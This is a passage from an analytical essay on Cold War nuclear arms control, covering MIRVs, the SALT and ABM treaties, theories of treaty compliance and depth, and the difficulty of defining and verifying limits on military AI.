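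MIRVs also undermined the reasoning behind equal numbers of launchers. If an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo, using single-warhead missiles takes two missiles to destroy one and leaves the attacker worse off, but one missile with ten warheads can destroy five. Targeting all 1,054 American silos this way would take 2,108 warheads, which 211 fully loaded SS-18s could deliver, and the Soviet Union built 308. The OSD Historical Office likewise describes a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles with MIRVs as a serious danger to Minuteman.

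This arithmetic assumes accurate, reliable warheads and ignores the American submarines and bombers that would have survived to retaliate. The danger may have been much smaller than many Americans feared, as the title of Podvig's article implies. Even so, by 1983 Kissinger was calling the disproportion between warheads and launchers the main cause of instability, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV*.

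### The ban that Washington did not pursue

Some American officials saw the problem in time. In June 1969 Smith warned that if negotiators left some weapons unlimited, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". He proposed that both sides stop where they were, with no MIRVs and no missile defences. Senator Edward Brooke had asked Nixon that April to propose an immediate halt to MIRV tests. Kissinger advised against it, telling Nixon that a moratorium would tie his hands.

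The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that a ban on MIRV tests would require on-site inspection. But according to Kieninger, the evidence suggested that satellites or radars could monitor such a ban. Arms Control Wonk (2016) reports that an official advisory committee under John McCloy, a veteran presidential adviser, told the Nixon administration the same thing.

A test ban would have worked only if it began before a country finished testing MIRVs, however, because after that nobody could tell from outside which of its missiles carried them. By June 1969 the United States had flown seven MIRV tests on Minuteman missiles and had scheduled 21 more over the following year, for a total of 28, roughly the number Harold Brown later said a reliable weapon needed. The United States made its first SALT proposals in April 1970, when this series of tests had only about two months left.

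The ABM Treaty then removed much of the official justification for MIRVs. American officials had defended them as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, which the treaty restricted to a token level. The United States kept deploying MIRVs anyway. This is hard to explain if stability was the main goal, but it fits both Maurer's argument about advantage and Cameron's argument about reassuring allies.

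The policy gave the United States an advantage for only a few years. Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that the American lead in warheads would last for the five years of the Interim Agreement even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. His forecast still held in November 1976, when the CIA's *US-USSR Offensive Strategic Force Balance* (1976) put the United States ahead in missile warheads and the Soviet Union ahead in delivery vehicles and throw-weight. Four years later, by Pym's count, the American lead in warheads had almost gone. Kieninger calls the decision on MIRVs self-defeating. William Hyland, who had worked on Kissinger's staff, later called it "a truly fateful decision" that harmed American security, according to Arms Control Wonk.

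### What the limits changed

Schelling's 1985 essay "What Went Wrong with Arms Control?" argued that arms control had "gone off the tracks". Arms Control Wonk's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (2013) quotes him calling the negotiations on offensive weapons "mostly mindless, without a guiding philosophy". Schelling complained, in Cameron's summary, that negotiators had argued over the number of weapons and neglected changes in accuracy, readiness, speed and the number of warheads available for each target, all of which could make a first strike more tempting. He wanted limits that would leave each side with weapons that could survive an attack but could not easily carry out a disarming one.

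Maurer's evidence suggests that Schelling was wrong about the absence of a philosophy, since Laird and Packard had a clear aim other than stability. But Schelling described the outcome accurately. *Reflections The SALT Process* records that William Perry, the Pentagon's research chief under Carter, testified in support of SALT II that SALT I had had essentially no success in reducing offensive weapons. Doty (1975) wrote in *Strategic Arms Limitation After SALT I* that the ceilings agreed at Vladivostok were high enough for both sides to continue most of their planned programmes. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* went further and accused the Soviet Union of using SALT I to legitimise a build-up it had already begun.

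SALT even helped produce some new weapons. Laird insisted on improving American forces, and Nixon needed the Pentagon and conservative voters to support the agreements. The administration therefore pressed ahead with the Trident submarine missile, the B-1 bomber and studies for a larger ICBM, the MX. Some of these programmes would probably have gone ahead without SALT, but Nixon's need for support made them harder to cancel.

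The freeze on launchers probably had its main effect on Soviet submarines, since Kissinger's staff expected Soviet shipyards to build well past the SALT ceiling without an agreement. Those officials were promoting the agreement, so their forecast may have been too high. Even without an agreement, the Soviet Union might have slowed construction once it could put several warheads on each missile.

The ABM Treaty did more, although in the 1970s Congress limited the United States more tightly than the treaty did. According to *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*, the army declared its one site operational in September 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to close it. By the late 1990s, the treaty was preventing the United States from deploying new defences that American officials wanted. The Clinton administration asked Russia to amend the treaty to allow them, but Russia refused. George W.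 Bush then withdrew from the treaty, and a wave of testing and deployment followed.

Predictability was another benefit. Each government knew roughly how many launchers the other could have in five years and did not have to plan for the worst case. The benefit is hard to measure, but both governments evidently valued it, since they kept to the Interim Agreement's limits after it expired.

### Charges of cheating

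The most serious charge of a Soviet violation concerned a very large radar that American satellites photographed in 1983, under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty did not allow a new early-warning radar there, because the site was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and the radar faced across Soviet territory. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it.

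The Reagan administration's other charges were harder to settle. It said that Soviet engineers were encrypting too many of their test signals, and that the SS-25 missile was a second new type of ICBM when SALT II allowed only one. Moscow called the SS-25 a modernised SS-13, so the dispute was over whether it stayed within the treaty's five per cent limit on changes to existing missiles, which outsiders could check only roughly. The Soviet Union had its own complaints, including one about the new American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland.

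Krepon judged that some of the American charges were true but most were exaggerated, and that Reagan administration officials compiled them to block new agreements. The Krasnoyarsk case supports both sides of the argument about verification. American satellites found the radar well before it could operate, as supporters of national technical means had promised. But the Soviet Union took six years to admit the violation, and the Standing Consultative Commission had no power to hurry it.

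### From SALT to START

Defenders of SALT also credit it with preparing the way for later treaties. In 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all of both countries' land-based medium-range missiles. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) followed in 1991. Maurer writes that START I required the Soviet Union to dismantle half its heavy ICBMs and cut its missile throw-weight by nearly 50 per cent. The treaty also limited each side to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules, which closed the largest gap in SALT.

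SALT contributed practical experience to these treaties, but it was not their only cause. Officials on both sides had spent years defining missile types, dismantling launchers and arguing over satellite photographs, so they did not have to work all of this out again. In 1975 Doty had already described the ABM Treaty as an introduction to "the practice of verified restraint". The INF Treaty, however, is hard to imagine without the change of leadership in Moscow. Krepon recalls that relations in the mid-1980s were so bad that several well-known experts, including Schelling, were predicting the death of arms control, and that the treaty surprised almost everybody.

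### The conditions of 1972

Only two governments had to agree, because Britain, France and China had so few nuclear weapons that the superpowers could sign without them. The three still complicated the talks. The Soviet Union wanted compensation for British and French submarines, and Laird had presented Safeguard partly as protection against a Chinese attack.

The two sides had also become roughly equal. In late 1966 McNamara expected the Soviet Union to have at most about 550 ICBM launchers by mid-1968, against 1,054 American ones. A freeze at those numbers would have left the Soviet Union permanently behind. By 1972 it had more launchers than the United States but worse technology, so each government could tell its critics that it had not accepted inferiority. Maurer finds the same pattern in the 1963 test ban, which Moscow accepted only after it had caught up in atmospheric testing.

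Launchers were easy to count from outside, and governments owned all of them. A limit on missile silos did not restrict any civilian industry. Nixon and Brezhnev could carry out the agreement by giving orders to their own armed forces, without regulating thousands of private companies.

The missiles were a mature technology. Both sides had operated silos and missile submarines for years and knew what they would be giving up. They found it much harder to limit newer weapons such as MIRVs and cruise missiles, whose military value was still growing. Missile defence is a partial exception, since Nixon and Brezhnev limited it while the technology was still immature. But the American system, Safeguard, was expensive and many senators doubted it would work, so Nixon had less to lose by restricting it. MIRVs, by contrast, were cheap and effective, and in 1969 the United States believed it was well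 ahead in developing them.

SALT alone doesn't show which of these five conditions an agreement needs. Equality, for example, was not essential in 1987, when the Soviet Union agreed under the INF Treaty to destroy about twice as many missiles as the United States. But even with all five conditions present, the superpowers took two and a half years to negotiate SALT, and the agreement left their most important new weapon unlimited.

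### New START and the Shenzhen declaration

The line of treaties that began with SALT ended with New START. It was due to expire in February 2021, but the United States and Russia extended it for five years, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* describes. The treaty did not provide for another extension. When it lapsed on 5 February 2026, the two countries had no treaty limiting their long-range nuclear forces and no agreed successor.

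Donald Trump has said that he wants a "new, improved and modernised" deal that includes China. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026), China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. A freeze at those levels would leave China with about an eighth of either rival's stockpile. An equal ceiling near the present American or Russian total would let China build thousands more warheads. China has consistently refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is so much smaller, a position similar to the Soviet Union's in 1964.

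On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, in the same week that Trump and Xi reached their understanding on military AI. They issued a short declaration, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Its first three points concern UN reform, supplies of refined petroleum and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

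Reagan and Gorbachev had already agreed on the sentence about nuclear war in 1985, and China, Russia and the United States had all endorsed it in January 2022, along with Britain and France. Gulf News' *Trump, Xi, Putin reaffirm nuclear war's catastrophic stakes at Shenzhen summit* notes that the promise of dialogue came without a deadline, a negotiating format or a commitment to a new treaty. The declaration does not limit weapons, so there is nothing to monitor. Putin told reporters that it did not set ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, welcomed the sentence on nuclear war but called for "action on disarmament diplomacy".

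SALT also started slowly. Johnson wrote to Kosygin in January 1967 to propose talks on strategic arms, and Kosygin agreed in principle five weeks later. The talks did not open until November 1969, and more than five years passed between Johnson's letter and the first agreements. But from the beginning Johnson proposed freezing both offensive missiles and missile defences, so Soviet officials knew which weapons the United States wanted to limit. The three leaders at Shenzhen did not name any weapon they were prepared to limit.

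## How can an agreement be kept and still change nothing?

The United States and the Soviet Union mostly kept to the SALT limits while adding thousands of warheads. Anyone who looked only at compliance would have rated both governments highly. In the 1990s, lawyers and political scientists argued over how much such a rating means.

### Compliance and depth

The American lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that governments generally tend to keep the treaties they sign. Officials don't have time to reconsider whether each rule is worth following, so they follow it unless something important has changed. Anyone in a ministry who proposes breaking a treaty has to persuade colleagues whose routine is to obey it. Governments also need not sign treaties that go against their interests. Scholars who shared this optimism concluded that threats of punishment add little.

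Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed that compliance was high but thought this might only show that most treaties require little. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts few mistakes at concerts there or in a district that did not cut its budget, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But an orchestra short of rehearsal time can avoid mistakes by playing easier music. Governments similarly choose what their treaties require, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

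Downs and colleagues proposed measuring an agreement's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. For a numerical limit, depth is the number of weapons a state would otherwise have built minus the number the limit allows, or zero if the limit allows more than the state would have built.

Suppose a state plans to build 100 autonomous attack aircraft. If it accepts a limit of 120, it can carry out its whole plan, pass every inspection and truthfully report full compliance. The limit's depth, meaning the number of planned aircraft the state must give up, is zero. A limit of 60 has a depth of 40, and it also gives the state a motive to cheat, because its generals wanted those 40 aircraft.

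| Limit | What the state does | Aircraft built | Complies? | Fewer than planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | Carries out its plan | 100 | Yes | 0 |
| 60 | Keeps to the limit | 60 | Yes | 40 |
| 60 | Secretly builds 20 extra | 80 | No | 20 |

The cheating state in the last row builds fewer aircraft than the law-abiding one in the first, but its cheating can still do harm. A rival that has honestly cut to 60 would face 80 aircraft while believing it faces 60.

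Outsiders rarely know the planned number, and a government can exaggerate it. If the state above announces a plan for 150, accepting a limit of 120 looks like a sacrifice of 30. Downs and colleagues suggest two rough substitutes, the level of weapons on the day of signing or a projection of the recent trend. These can differ. In 1972 the United States was building no new land-based launchers, so the freeze on them did not constrain it by either measure. But if Kissinger's staff were right that the Soviet Union would otherwise have had 80 to 85 missile submarines within five years, the ceiling of 62 had a depth of about 20 submarines, even though it exceeded the number then in service.

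### Why deep agreements tempt states to cheat

Downs and colleagues used tariffs to show how the temptation to cheat grows with the depth of an agreement. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them equally. Both gain from the deal, but each could gain more for a while by raising its own tariff while the other's stayed low. A country will keep to the deal only if it would gain less by cheating than it would lose when the other retaliated by suspending the agreement.

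The model discounts future benefits by 5 per cent a period. If the treaty is suspended for two periods, the cheater loses 0.95 + 0.95², or about 1.85, times the benefit the treaty brings in one period. If it is suspended permanently, the cheater loses 19 times that benefit. As the agreed tariff cut gets larger, the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the threat has to be more severe. A two-period suspension is enough to deter cheating on a tariff cut of 5 per cent, but even a permanent one cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

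These figures depend on assumptions about trade and do not apply to weapons, but the general relationship probably does, as long as each side would like to keep its own weapons while the other gives them up. Governments that are unwilling or unable to punish cheating will then tend to sign shallow agreements, and their compliance will look excellent.

SALT fits this pattern. SALT II let the number of land-based missiles with MIRVs grow by 40 per cent between its signing and 1985, and the total number of nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent. The arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat noted the "remarkable compatibility" between the treaty's limits and the two sides' existing plans. Similarly, most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals credited to the Montreal Protocol of 1987 came before countries ratified it.

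The INF Treaty and START I fit this argument poorly, since both required large cuts and neither included penalties for cheating. Downs and colleagues admit that deep agreements without much enforcement exist, but they doubt that these two were as deep as they appear, because the Soviet political system that would otherwise have built more missiles was disappearing. Their explanation is more convincing for START I, signed five months before the Soviet Union dissolved, than for the INF Treaty of 1987. It also shows a weakness in the idea of depth, because anyone who wants to call a treaty shallow can usually argue that the state would have disarmed anyway.

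### Do states break agreements on purpose?

Chayes and Chayes blame most violations on ambiguous wording, governments that lack the means to do what they promised, and social or economic changes that nobody controls, rather than on calculation. Limited means delayed the destruction of chemical weapons, for example. The United States and Russia both missed the Chemical Weapons Convention's final deadline of 2012 because safely burning or neutralising tens of thousands of tonnes of poison was slow and expensive. Retaliation would not have helped, and other members instead pressed them to finish, which Russia did in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

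The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fits the theory less well. The five leading naval powers agreed to scrap battleships and limit new ones. Downs and colleagues call it the most ambitious arms control agreement that existed when they wrote, and also the one with the most compliance problems. Japan's cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser were each 20 per cent heavier than declared, which is too large an excess to be explained by a misunderstanding of the treaty's wording. The case of the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* is less clear. They displaced about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, but the US Navy relied on a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack.

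Chayes and Chayes have a better reply to the charge that treaties require little. They argue that negotiation can change what governments want, because officials from different departments examine a problem together and sometimes discover interests they had not recognised. If so, a treaty may look shallow when it is signed because the talks have already changed the governments' plans. Laird's support for a limit on missile defences is a partial example, although Congress was the main reason he changed his mind.

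The international whaling convention's quotas are one of the clearest cases of a rule that everyone followed to no effect. Members complied fully, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

### How agreements become hollow

An agreement can be kept and still change nothing if it bans something that nobody wants. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 forbids states from placing nuclear weapons on the ocean floor more than 12 miles from the coast. Neither superpower had any there. Both already had missile submarines, which could move and hide, so missiles fixed to the seabed would have added little. The treaty did not restrict the submarines. Its members have kept it for more than fifty years without dismantling anything.

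A ban on something the parties do not want to do can still begin to constrain them later, as the ABM Treaty did in the 1990s. An early ban on an unwanted military use of AI might come to matter in the same way, but signing it would be weak evidence of restraint at the time. The same applies to promises such as the 2024 US-China statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

A ban on a weapon that a state wants can be hollow if nobody can check compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. A government that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the treaty required little more of it. The Soviet Union signed and then expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat,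 a nominally civilian organisation founded in the 1970s that employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain, and President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted to the biological weapons programme in 1992. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a system of inspections from 1995 to 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that the inspections would not catch cheats and would expose the biotechnology industry's secrets. Negotiators on military AI would face much the same objection, since inspectors would again have to examine a technology that is mostly civilian.

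Negotiators can also reach agreement by leaving out the hardest issue. The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where tests are harder to tell from earthquakes. The United States had wanted seven on-site inspections a year to check an underground ban, and the Soviet Union had offered two or three. To win the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Kennedy administration promised an active programme of underground testing. Both superpowers then moved their tests underground and carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. SALT I similarly limited launchers but left out MIRVs.

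The test ban stopped superpower tests from spreading radioactive fallout around the world, although France and China continued testing in the atmosphere for years. It was a deep agreement as a public health measure but did little to limit weapons development. To judge an agreement's depth, one therefore has to decide which behaviour matters. Rules requiring a person to approve each target could likewise reduce some mistakes without slowing the race to build better targeting software.

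Vague terms cause a different problem, because they let each side interpret the deal in its own way. According to Downs and colleagues, the Washington Naval Treaty left "naval base" and "fortification" undefined, which made it harder to establish how far Japan had broken its promise not to fortify its Pacific islands. The SALT negotiators similarly failed to define a "heavy" missile. Vagueness is sometimes deliberate and useful. *Technology and politics*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, explains that treaties left "national technical means" undefined to avoid long arguments and to make room for new technology. But a government may then refuse to recognise some new sensor as a legitimate means of verification, in which case the treaty's ban on interference would not protect the sensor.

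Precise definitions can also make a rule hollow. The treaty on cluster munitions appears to impose a sweeping ban, but its definitions exempt certain weapons.

Finally, governments can find negotiations more useful than an agreement. In 1971 Senator Mike Mansfield proposed halving the American force of about 300,000 troops in Europe. Nixon's officials replied that the United States should not withdraw troops unilaterally when it could trade the cuts for Soviet withdrawals, and the Senate rejected the proposal. NATO and the Warsaw Pact opened talks on mutual force reductions in Vienna in 1973, which gave opponents of troop cuts in Washington a continuing argument against them. The two sides disputed for years how many soldiers the Warsaw Pact had, and ended the talks in February 1989 without a treaty.

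New talks began the next month and in November 1990 produced the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which required deep cuts in tanks, artillery and aircraft. The diplomats' experience probably helped, but Gorbachev had by then decided to withdraw forces, a decision that fifteen years of meetings had not brought about.

Companies and governments can use statements of principle in the same way. Lamberth and Scharre warn that dialogue on military AI could become "ethics-washing", in which respectable language makes abuses seem legitimate. They want governments to back their principles with visible action.

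### What past attempts have in common

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), the longer report that preceded their 2023 article, provides the broadest evidence on which agreements work. Its table of historical attempts, which Scharre first compiled for a doctoral thesis, runs from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. It covers treaties, papal decrees, export arrangements and cases of unspoken restraint, and lists the weapon, type of rule, legal status, motive and outcome for each. A rule counts as successful if it restrained what states developed, built, deployed or used, even if there were a few violations.

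The table has 44 entries, and their verdicts fall into these groups.

| Verdict | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Successful or largely successful | 24 | Blinding lasers, chemical weapons, nuclear weapons on the seabed |
| Partly successful | 5 | Incendiary weapons, missile exports |
| Short-lived or later collapsed | 6 | Naval limits of 1922 to 1936, missile defences |
| Failed | 6 | Crossbows, gas shells in 1899, submarine warfare |
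| Unknown | 3 | Poisoned arrows in ancient India |

The table's success rate, 24 of the 41 attempts with a known outcome, is a poor guide to the odds for a new treaty. The table mostly leaves out negotiations that produced nothing, such as the Vienna talks on troops. One entry can also cover several treaties. SALT I, SALT II and three later agreements on nuclear weapons share a single rating of "successful". Downs and colleagues found little depth in SALT. Scharre and Lamberth counted it as a success because states observed real limits, but they did not estimate what each state would have built otherwise. The Seabed Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also count as successes, the latter "with some exceptions".

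Only three entries in Scharre and Lamberth's table concern numerical limits on forces, as SALT did, and their record is mixed. The nuclear limits are listed as a success, the naval treaties were short-lived, and the limits on conventional forces in Europe collapsed. The nuclear entry needs updating, because Scharre and Lamberth published the table in October 2022, four months before Russia suspended New START. The table also omits a success, the Rush-Bagot Agreement of 1817, which limited British and American warships on the Great Lakes. *Crisis in Arms Control* (1984) describes it as an exceptional and durable achievement in a period when negotiated arms control had accomplished very little.

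Scharre and Lamberth group the features associated with successful agreements under desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends mainly on how useful the weapon is, weighed against how horrible or destabilising it seems. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, yet states have largely given up chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones because they find nuclear weapons so much more valuable. Chemical weapons do have some military use, since even the threat of gas forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks. But most of the successful agreements cover weapons that are not especially effective, as the theory of depth would predict.

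The feasibility of an agreement depends on whether states can define the rule clearly, obey it, check compliance and bring in everyone whose cooperation they need. In wartime, complete bans have lasted better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Before the First World War, maritime law required a submarine to surface and warn a merchant ship before sinking it. Germany tried to comply at first, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. Of the table's three rules on how states could use a weapon, two failed and one had mixed success.

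Accidents can destroy a rule that both sides want to keep. In the summer of 1940, Britain and Germany were still holding back from bombing each other's cities. In August, German crews went off course and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler answered with the Blitz. A limit on autonomous weapons could collapse in the same way if a software fault looked like a deliberate attack.

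The US-Soviet treaties had complicated rules and still worked for long periods. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to the treaties having only two parties and applying in peacetime, when armed forces are under less pressure to break the rules. The table also supports their view that legal form matters less than fear of retaliation, since all six of its non-binding or unspoken arrangements had at least some success. Scharre and Lamberth cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

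Scharre and Lamberth recommend basing rules for new technologies on a weapon's purpose, because negotiators are bad at predicting technical details. The ban on blinding lasers is such a rule, but militaries gave up little by accepting it because they could still use lasers to dazzle an enemy temporarily. A purpose-based rule would be harder to keep if armed forces highly valued the purpose it banned.

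### What modest texts can do

Confidence-building measures avoid much of this difficulty because they don't restrict either side's weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a message between Moscow and Washington could take half a day to arrive and be decoded. The hotline agreement of June 1963 set up a direct teleprinter link.

In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Johnson and Kosygin exchanged messages over the hotline for several days. When Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty* by mistake, Johnson told Kosygin that American carrier aircraft were heading towards the scene only to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have read the flights as American entry into the war. American and Soviet leaders used the hotline again during the war of October 1973, when the United States put its forces, including nuclear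 ones, on higher alert after Brezhnev threatened to send troops to the Middle East. The hotline did not prevent that crisis because Brezhnev's threat was not a misunderstanding that a message could correct.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 required American and Soviet warships to change how they behaved. They had spent years shadowing and harassing each other, and in May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet ships twice in two days. The two navies agreed to stay clear of each other's formations, to stop simulating attacks by aiming guns and missiles at each other's ships, and to use shared signals. Their officers met every year to go through complaints.

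The agreement removed no ships, but it had some depth because it required captains to stop doing things they had been doing. It was also easy to check, since the crew of a harassed ship saw the violation at once and could retaliate. The annual meetings continued through the invasion of Afghanistan and the collapse of SALT II. Dangerous encounters became less common, although improving relations may explain part of the change. They did not stop altogether. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea in a dispute over the right to pass through Soviet waters.

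Modest agreements can also lead to stricter ones. In October 1963 the UN General Assembly called on states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and in 1967 the Outer Space Treaty made this a legal obligation. Rules against poison took much longer to tighten. France and the Holy Roman Empire agreed in 1675 not to use poisoned bullets, and the Hague conferences of 1899 and 1907 banned poison in war. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires states to destroy their stocks and admit inspectors, came only in 1993.

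European governments made similar progress with military exercises. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, they agreed to announce exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. In Stockholm in 1986, they lowered the threshold to 13,000 and accepted on-site inspections that no government could refuse. The Vienna Document of 1990 added yearly exchanges of data on forces and weapons. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* recommends a similarly gradual approach to emerging technologies, in which separate norms, rules of behaviour and transparency measures together form a wider system.

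These successes are easy to remember because something came of them. In 1899 governments also agreed to a temporary ban on dropping explosives from balloons, and within two decades aircraft were bombing cities. Weak rules on space weapons may have become stronger quickly because neither superpower saw much military value in putting bombs into orbit. A modest agreement looks more promising if it already changes behaviour in some small way, as the naval agreement did, or if it commits the parties to supply information they previously kept secret.

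### False reassurance and unequal compliance

An agreement can leave a country worse off than no agreement if it makes that country relax while its rival does not. Robert Kaufman, a historian of interwar naval arms control cited by Downs and colleagues, found that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations of the naval treaty. Domestic politics discouraged officials from responding to the violations they did know about. Downs and colleagues also cite "After Detection—What?", a 1961 article by the strategist Fred Iklé, which argued that detecting a violation helps only if somebody is prepared to act on the evidence.

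Open societies may find it harder to cheat, since legislators and journalists can expose a secret programme. If only one side has to worry about leaks, an unverified promise constrains that side more, as the Biological Weapons Convention did. American governments have repeatedly accused Moscow of exploiting this imbalance. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020), written by the State Department official then in charge of arms control, reviews 35 years of American assessments. Those assessments come from one of the parties, and the Reagan administration's charges were of mixed quality.

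*Great strategic debate* concluded that nobody had gained a significant advantage by cheating on SALT I, the 1974 treaty on the size of underground nuclear tests or the Biological Weapons Convention. This is a reasonable judgement about SALT, because a few hidden launchers would not have changed the balance. It is less comforting about germ weapons, because although the Soviet Union never used its arsenal in a war, Western governments had little idea of its size and could not have prepared for it properly.

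Confidence-building measures can fail in a similar way. In the winter of 2021–22 Russia assembled more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine and described their activities as exercises. Ukraine invoked a clause of the Vienna Document that requires a state to explain unusual military activity, but Russia gave no explanation. It invaded on 24 February 2022 and stopped exchanging data under the document in 2023. The Vienna Document had made routine exercises less alarming for three decades, but it depended on governments that wanted to reassure their neighbours. Russia's silence in February 2022 was still useful to the governments that treated it as a warning.

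## Could a limit on military AI be defined and checked?

A limit on military AI would often concern something satellites can't photograph, such as whether a targeting program waits for a person's approval. To check compliance, a government would need access to its rival's computers, which the rival would have good reasons to refuse. Troops are easier to observe. In the winter of 2021–22, Ukraine could see Russia's troops even though Russia refused to explain them.

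### The price of letting a rival look

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off would arise if China promised to keep no more than 500 autonomous drones at bases near Taiwan and let American inspectors count them. The inspectors would also learn which hangars held the drones, how many were broken and how quickly crews could launch the rest. In a war, that knowledge would help American forces destroy the drones on the ground. If China admitted fewer inspectors to fewer bases, it would reveal less, but the United States would be less sure that China wasn't keeping another hundred drones somewhere else.

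The two governments can agree only if some level of access satisfies the United States without endangering China. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, recounts Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is so rare because often no such level exists. He adds that the problem is worst when outside observation isn't enough and inspectors would have to enter places where forbidden and permitted work go on together. SALT largely avoided this problem because satellites could count silos.

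Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, identified two features of a technology that ease or worsen the trade-off. One is how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use. If the two look alike, monitors have to inspect more closely to tell them apart. The other is how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. The more deeply it is integrated, the more a close inspection reveals about things unrelated to the treaty.

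| Technology | Telling military from civilian use | Integration | What a monitor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Easy, since a silo has no civilian purpose | Slight | Satellites |
| Biotechnology | Hard, since a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents | Deep | Inspectors inside factories |
| AI software | Hard, since the same model can work for a bank or an army | Deep | Access to computer systems |
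| Large AI data centres | Easy to find, but hard to tell what they are computing | Deep | Satellites for the site, records or inspectors for the work |

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone" because its military and civilian uses are often identical and it is spread throughout the economy. A monitor would need access to both military and commercial secrets. A September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which the news site Minval carried in Russian, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. Governments built those weapons and still control them tightly, and they can track nuclear material far better than AI's components, which come mostly from private companies.

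Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise instead of limiting AI itself. A group of leading states and companies, which they call an "AI cartel", would require military systems to carry verifiable watermarks, run on distinct hardware or follow particular safety protocols. Companies might join because governments would pay more for approved systems and shut others out of valuable markets. This could work fairly well for systems that a government buys openly. But a government that wanted to hide a military system could leave off the watermark and run it on ordinary hardware. Its rivals would then have to search the civilian economy for it, which the cartel was supposed to make unnecessary.

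### Two missiles that looked the same

Researchers who write about AI agreements often turn to nuclear history despite these differences. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 such works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* and argued that a successful nuclear policy can be instructive even if it would not work for AI, because it helps to know why it would not. One example is a problem that inspectors faced under the 1987 INF Treaty.

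The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, which carried three warheads, but allowed the longer-range SS-25, which carried one. According to Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, the two missiles were identical on the outside, so an inspector could not tell by looking whether a supposed SS-25 was really an SS-20. The Soviet Union was very unlikely to let Americans take its warheads apart, so experts developed equipment that measured the neutrons coming from them. Neutrons pass through a missile's casing, and three warheads give a different pattern from one. Inspectors could therefore identify the missile without opening it or disrupting the base much.

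This worked because the two missiles differed physically in a way that the Soviet Union could not disguise with a quick adjustment. Inspectors also learned little from the measurement beyond what they needed to know, which limited the harm from disclosure.

An inspector with a neutron detector compares a reading with an objective standard that both sides' experts accept. Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, point out that nobody has an equivalent instrument for AI. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal calculations produce its behaviour, hope to provide something similar, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally regard as conclusive.

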